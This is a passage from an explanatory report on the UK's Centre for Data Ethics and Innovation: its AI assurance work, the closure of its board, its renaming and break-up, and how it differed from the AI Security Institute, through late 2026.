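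The Centre could do little by itself to raise demand for assurance. In his foreword to the roadmap, the technology minister Chris Philp promised that a white paper would present assurance as a "market-based means of managing AI risks" and a complement to regulation. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, set five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply these in their own fields, without a new Act. Assurance techniques and technical standards would help organisations follow the principles and show that they had done so. But the white paper did not oblige anyone to have a system checked, so demand still depended on older laws, on customers and on companies' concern for their reputations.

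### What the Centre built, and what the market looked like

The Centre's next steps were mostly educational. In late 2022 it published an industry survey covering recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Companies lacked people with the right skills, were unsure what regulators expected and struggled to identify which techniques and standards suited them. In June 2023 the Centre responded with a portfolio of case studies in which firms described how they had assured real systems. An introductory guide followed in February 2024, and guidance for employers buying recruitment software in March. These publications helped companies that already wanted to check their systems, but gave other companies little reason to start.

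For DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Unit then measured the AI assurance market. It estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance, employed 12,572 people and added £1.01 billion a year to the economy. Relative to the size of the economy, the market was bigger than in the United States, Germany or France. The number of specialised firms had risen from 17 in a 2023 study to 84.

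The total of 524 firms overstates the market for independent checks. The largest group was 225 AI developers, and another 33 were companies that used AI and did their own assurance. The 84 specialists accounted for £0.36 billion of the value. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the total of 524 but also estimates that there are 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so the size of the industry depends heavily on which firms one counts.

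DSIT also found that the quality of AI assurance was unclear. Britain had no fully active certification scheme for it, so the market could not yet offer a quality mark. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, had found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. As in 2021, most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% knew of risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules. Members of the public in focus groups said they would not trust checks that came only from a profit-making developer. They looked for familiar brands and quality marks rather than long explanations.

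### The self-assessment tool that DSIT dropped

In November 2024 DSIT opened a consultation on a draft questionnaire called AI Management Essentials. The questionnaire condensed an international management standard, the EU's AI Act and an American risk framework into a free self-assessment for any company. It covered how the company managed AI, not whether its products worked. DSIT hoped to build it into government procurement, so that firms selling AI to the state would have to show basic good practice.

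The consultation drew 65 responses, most of them favourable. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), an "overwhelming majority" agreed that a procurement requirement would give firms a strong incentive to manage AI well. Respondents warned that small firms would struggle with the technical questions, that companies using bought-in AI could not see how it had been built, and that somebody would have to audit the answers. Many suggested separate versions for different kinds of company, and lighter or later requirements for small ones.

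In February 2026, a year after the consultation closed, DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or make it a condition of government contracts. It planned simpler guidance for small firms that use AI. Simplifying is reasonable, since it is hard to write one questionnaire that suits both a large software company and a ten-person firm. But that difficulty does not explain why DSIT gave up on procurement, where respondents had proposed ways to protect small suppliers. Procurement was one of the few ways the government could have created demand for assurance without passing a law.

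### The 2025 plan for independent checkers

The Unit no longer existed by September 2025, when DSIT published its plan for third-party assurance. DSIT considered raising its quality by certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms. It chose to begin with individuals, arguing that standards for testing AI were too new and that certifying a process could imply a consensus that did not exist.

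DSIT promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and map the information checkers need from their clients. It also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

Progress has been slow. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains Britain's measurement standards, announced in January 2026 that it would run a new Centre for AI Measurement to deliver the fund's objectives. The government put £10.5 million into it, as Horton (2026) reported in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*. If that money came out of the £11 million, it left very little for other applicants. Crick noted that in September the centre was still asking for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first.

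The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the plan, for an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional institute for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists members including UKAS, the national accreditation body, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. In *One year on* (2026), a notice for a meeting that September, the technology trade association techUK described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way. It also acknowledged that the industry had no agreed framework of competences and no professional body to uphold standards.

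The clearest progress is on standards for managing AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which the Centre had wanted as a priority, came out in December 2023, and UKAS has been developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against it. But like the abandoned questionnaire, the standard covers how a company runs its AI work and cannot show that a particular CV-screening tool is fair.

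*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the DSIT body that tests the most capable AI models, help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify the firms that meet them. This would give buyers a list of approved suppliers, but it depends on the kind of agreed requirements that DSIT thought premature a year earlier.

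The trade association techUK declared for its December 2026 conference, *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026), that a British AI assurance industry "has emerged". That is true and a real change from 2021, but on the Centre's own terms only half of the aim has been met. The market is growing, but it does not yet have the standards, profession or public evidence of results that would justify calling it effective.

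### Can the market come before the rules?

Critics can object that assurance without agreed standards, access to systems or legal duties may create unjustified confidence. A developer can choose a friendly auditor, limit what it sees, have it check only what looks good, and publish the result as proof of responsibility. In the extended roadmap, the Centre warned of "ethics washing" and of certificates that create false confidence. It cited two failures in mature industries. Volkswagen programmed cars to cheat emissions tests, and credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage debt before the 2008 crash. Those checks failed despite existing standards and regulators, so checks could fail more easily in a field that lacked both.

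Defenders of the roadmap can reply that a market has to exist before rules can rely on it. If Parliament required audits before there were competent auditors or sound methods, companies would buy worthless ones. The history of accountancy gives this argument some support, since the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales received its royal charter in 1880, two decades before the Companies Act 1900 made audits compulsory for companies generally. A more recent warning comes from New York City, which has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there, they found only 18 published audits. The law let employers decide whether their software fell within its scope.

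This is a good argument for preparing before legislating, but not for leaving duties out indefinitely. The Centre had listed regulation among its six priorities because it expected that companies would buy the wrong checks without it, and DSIT's 2024 findings confirmed this. The problem is clearest with access, because an auditor cannot insist on seeing a model when the client can hire someone less demanding. A voluntary map of information needs will not change that. A duty limited to high-risk uses such as recruitment, with a stated minimum of access, would require far fewer auditors than a general one.

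### Privacy technology, public attitudes and other work

The Centre also worked on ways to use data without exposing it. It ran challenges on privacy-enhancing technologies with American agencies, with prizes totalling $1.6 million. Entrants had to use federated learning, in which several organisations each train a shared model on their own records and pass on only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still leak information about individuals, so the teams had to add further protections, and other teams then attacked their systems. One task was to detect suspicious international payments without pooling banks' customer data, and the other was to predict who would catch a disease in a pandemic. The winners were announced at the Summit for Democracy in March 2023. On the American side, a Rutgers University team won the payments task and a Carnegie Mellon University team won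 the pandemic task. All the teams used artificial data, so the results show that the methods are feasible but not how well they would work in a real bank or health service.

From 2021 the Centre also ran a regular survey of public attitudes to data and AI. Each wave questioned several thousand adults online, and interviewers telephoned a smaller group with little experience of digital technology, whom an online survey would miss. By the third wave, in 2023, more people felt able to explain what AI was, but "scary" was still among the words they most often associated with it. This casts some doubt on the hope that better information would be enough to build trust. DSIT published a fourth wave in December 2024.

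Three smaller projects dealt with trust in particular settings. In 2020 the Centre examined data sharing between public bodies and warned that public trust in it was weak, partly because people knew so little about it. In 2021 it studied data intermediaries, organisations that manage access to data for the people or companies it comes from. In 2022 it advised on self-driving vehicles, proposing ways for regulators to deal with safety, fairness and the explanation of crashes.

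## Why was it renamed and then disbanded, and how did it differ from the AI Safety Institute?

Between September 2023 and January 2025 the Centre lost its board, was renamed, and then stopped being a separate body. Ministers gave an administrative reason for each step, and much of the work continued in other teams. Meanwhile the government built a much larger body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Some people close to the Centre believed the government's new interest in frontier AI had crowded out their work. They were partly right, but the Centre had begun to lose its independent role in 2021, two years before AISI existed.

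### The last board meeting

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created DSIT in February 2023, and the Centre moved there from DCMS. That year the government also set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI under the venture capitalist Ian Hogarth and planned an international summit on AI safety for November.

The Centre's board met for the last time on 5 September. According to the minutes, staff began with their contribution to the government's work on "AI safety". Much of it had little to do with safety in any sense. Staff were setting up the Manchester Prize, an AI prize worth £1 million a year, and helping with policy on skills and computing power. Board members objected that the term was ambiguous. Staff explained that, for the taskforce and the summit, "safety" meant long-term risks from frontier AI, a definition that would exclude problems such as a biased CV-screening tool.

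The members also worried that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" would leave too few staff for algorithmic transparency. John Whittingdale, the minister who had dropped the plan for a statutory footing in 2021, joined the meeting towards the end. They told him that the framing of the summit might be divisive, and asked how the Centre's work would get support when the department had competing AI priorities. The minutes record that he thanked them, but they don't record an answer.

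These minutes are better evidence than the later interviews because the Centre's officials wrote them and the board members spoke before the closure became a public dispute. They show that the board saw a threat to the Centre's other work, but not how many staff had moved or what work was delayed as a result.

### Two explanations for the closure

The board closed on 9 September. DSIT did not announce the closure, and it edited the board's web page without alerting subscribers. The Record discovered this later that month.

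Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, told the Lords in October that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the Centre would now use "a broader pool of expertise" from across the department. The terms had ended, but that explains only why those members left, because ministers had recruited new members in 2021 and could have done so again. One former member said in Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* that there had "certainly" been an option to continue.

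The second part is more persuasive. A department can match experts to projects more closely if it isn't limited to the same eight people. But board members were appointed through the public appointments process and could raise any subject at meetings whose minutes were published, whereas with a pool, officials choose whom to consult and about what. It was also unclear who would be in the pool. The former member had heard that DSIT would pick outside experts, while Camrose spoke of expertise within the department. And the government had not rejected formal boards in general, since it had appointed one for the Frontier AI Taskforce in early September.

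Insiders blamed a loss of interest among ministers and a turn towards frontier risks. The former board member said the taskforce was concerned with generative AI and national security, whereas the Centre had studied "actual tools that are being used". The member also suggested that existential risks appealed to politicians because they could discuss them without examining the government's own use of AI. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives by someone who had just lost a seat on the board. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, spoke of "strong suspicions" without saying what they were, and said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

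Four departing board members were warmer in public, praising the staff and their projects in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). The Centre had written that the board's terms had ended, but Marion Oswald referred to "the disbanding of the Advisory Board" and hoped that the Centre would keep its "distinct identity".

### A new name and a break-up

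On 6 February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) said the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. This fairly described the Centre's work since 2021. The new name dropped the word "ethics" and emphasised adoption, which was now the department's priority.

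The change was part of the government's response to the consultation on its AI white paper. The trade news site UKAuthority reported that DSIT also dropped the name of the Office for AI that day, on the grounds that AI had become central to the whole department, and said it was strengthening its AI policy directorate and AISI. Most of the new money went to research. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* reported £90 million for nine research hubs and £10 million for regulators. The response did benefit the Unit in one way, by announcing that departments would have to use its transparency standard.

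The Unit lasted less than a year under its new name. By January 2025 a Labour government had expanded the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team that builds and oversees digital services across government, and created an AI Opportunities Unit to promote the use of AI in the economy. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced on 22 January that its work and staff would be divided as follows:

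- GDS took the public-sector work on responsible AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies;
- the AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize;
- DSIT's Digital Inclusion team took the research on public attitudes.

The stated aim was to put specialists close to the people driving adoption. This can work well because an ethics adviser who sits with a project team hears about problems early. It also means the adviser reports to managers who are responsible for finishing the project.

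That October Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, answered several written questions. In Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), he said the renaming had not changed the remit, though the functions had evolved since 2018. In Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025), dated 20 October, he repeated the three-way division, including the move of public-sector work to GDS. The next day, in an answer about staffing that Parallel Parliament also reproduces, he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the Unit's functions and those of GDS. The Unit had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate", and other DSIT policy teams had absorbed its functions.

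The two answers are hard to reconcile. Perhaps officials meant that the staff had merged with an existing data ethics team, so that no part of GDS matched the old Unit. The first answer fits later evidence better, since the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* lists a Responsible Data and AI Team as its contact in 2026. Because of the second answer, Murray gave no number for the staff still doing this work. The Unit had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff in March 2024, compared with "up to 50" at the Centre in early 2021, but nobody outside government can tell whether the decline continued after the break-up.

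### How AISI differed

The government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the November 2023 summit. AISI and the CDEI, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, then sat in the same department for over a year but had very different jobs and resources.

| | The Centre, later the Unit | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Advice on governing data and AI, then help with responsible adoption | Research on serious risks from advanced AI |
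| Systems studied | Mainly tools already in use, such as software for sifting CVs or forecasting crime | The most capable models, in some cases before release |
| Methods | Reviews, surveys, guidance, standards and pilot projects | Experiments on the models themselves |
| Money | £9 million as an initial allocation | £100 million for the taskforce; £66 million a year by 2025 |
| Staff | Up to 50 in 2021, about 33 in March 2024 | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |
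| Access to companies' models | Whatever a company chose to share | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute |

AISI's 2025 budget and staff figures come from its own website. The gap in funding is wide, although the sums are not directly comparable because the £9 million dates from before the Centre opened and testing frontier models requires expensive engineers and computers.

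The Centre mostly learned about systems from the people who built, bought or studied them, whereas AISI can run a model and watch what it does. Such experiments can reveal behaviour that the developer did not know about and that a survey or an impact assessment would miss. But they cannot show how an employer or a council will use the model, which the Centre's reviews did examine.

Neither the Centre nor AISI had legal protection. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make AISI an arm's-length body and make the developers' voluntary commitments binding. In July 2026 a member of the House of Lords, writing in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, was still hoping for a general AI bill. AISI therefore depends on companies' cooperation and ministers' support, as the Centre did, but it has had far more of both.

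Ministers are free to redirect the AI Safety Institute and have already done so. When they launched it in 2023, they included bias and misinformation among the risks it would explore. In February 2025, weeks after the Unit's break-up, they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

### Did one displace the other?

The two bodies arguably complemented each other. A government needs to know both whether a model can help someone build a weapon and whether a council's fraud software is fair. AISI's tests address only the first question, and the Centre could not have run them. The Centre's programmes also continued after AISI was set up. The Fairness Innovation Challenge chose its winners in 2024, and the Unit measured the market for AI assurance the same year.

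The timing also makes it less likely that frontier AI caused the Centre's decline. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, ministers gave up on putting the Centre on a statutory footing and made it a delivery team. When they broke up the Unit in 2025, they sent its staff to teams that promote the use of AI, and none of its listed programmes went to AISI.

The case for displacement rests mostly on events in 2023. The final minutes suggest that staff time was under pressure, and the government gave the taskforce a formal board just as the Centre was losing its own. Lawrence called the focus on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities at or above human level, "a misleading framing", arguing that even people who expect it still have to decide how to govern AI now. Three years later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that ministers had taken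 important steps on some risks, especially those to national security, but that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation.

This evidence shows that frontier AI displaced the Centre as a priority for ministers, but not that AISI took the Centre's budget or that the Centre would have kept its board if AISI had not existed. A government that had already decided it did not need an independent adviser on everyday AI could easily have closed the board anyway.

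The division of labour has also become less clear, because public bodies now want to build services on the same general-purpose models that AISI tests. A model that passes a security test can still give a caller the wrong advice about benefits, so somebody also has to test the finished service.

### Where the work sits in late 2026

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office with responsibility for AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector, and GDS went to DCMS, the Centre's original home. AISI has stayed close to the prime minister. In September its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce in Burnham's office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

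The position of the Centre's former work is less clear. Algorithmic transparency had gone to GDS, but it also concerns how the public sector adopts AI, and the Cabinet Office did not say which department would be responsible for it. Penketh reported that summer, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, that BCS, which leads the consortium trying to build an AI assurance profession, was also awaiting confirmation of where in government the consortium would be placed.

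In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank the Institute for Government, Dunlop pointed out that the new AI minister works across two departments, neither of which hosts GDS. The peer in Computer Weekly feared that GDS would struggle to impose standards from DCMS, since its authority had come from being close to the centre of government. That may overstate how well the old arrangement worked, because, as Dunlop noted, GDS also had trouble driving digital change from the Cabinet Office. But a transparency standard without statutory backing does need a sponsor that other departments will listen to.

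The Unit's farewell notice had also promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The Government Digital Service (GDS) set one up, but it took more than a year to meet. Its terms of reference, on the page *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025), describe an informal group whose unpaid members give one or two hours a month. It can examine individual government projects, but ministers need not follow its advice, and private companies' use of AI is outside its scope. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, chairs it. The same page lists 14 other members, including Lawrence, the last chair of the Centre's board.

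The panel first met on 2 March 2026. At its second meeting, on 3 June, it spent much of its time on how the government tells the public about its AI tools, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026). It also reviewed Gov Voice, a programme to use generative AI in government call centres, and began to look at AI tutors for schools.

Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, reported that public bodies find it hard to test what language models tell people, partly because they often lack a collection of good past answers for comparison. Tennison described the panel as a pilot that is "not a governance body" and cannot vouch for whether public bodies are using AI responsibly. The panel is due to write a final report when its first year ends in March 2027. Under its terms, the recommendation on whether to continue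 it goes to a minister in DSIT, which no longer exists.
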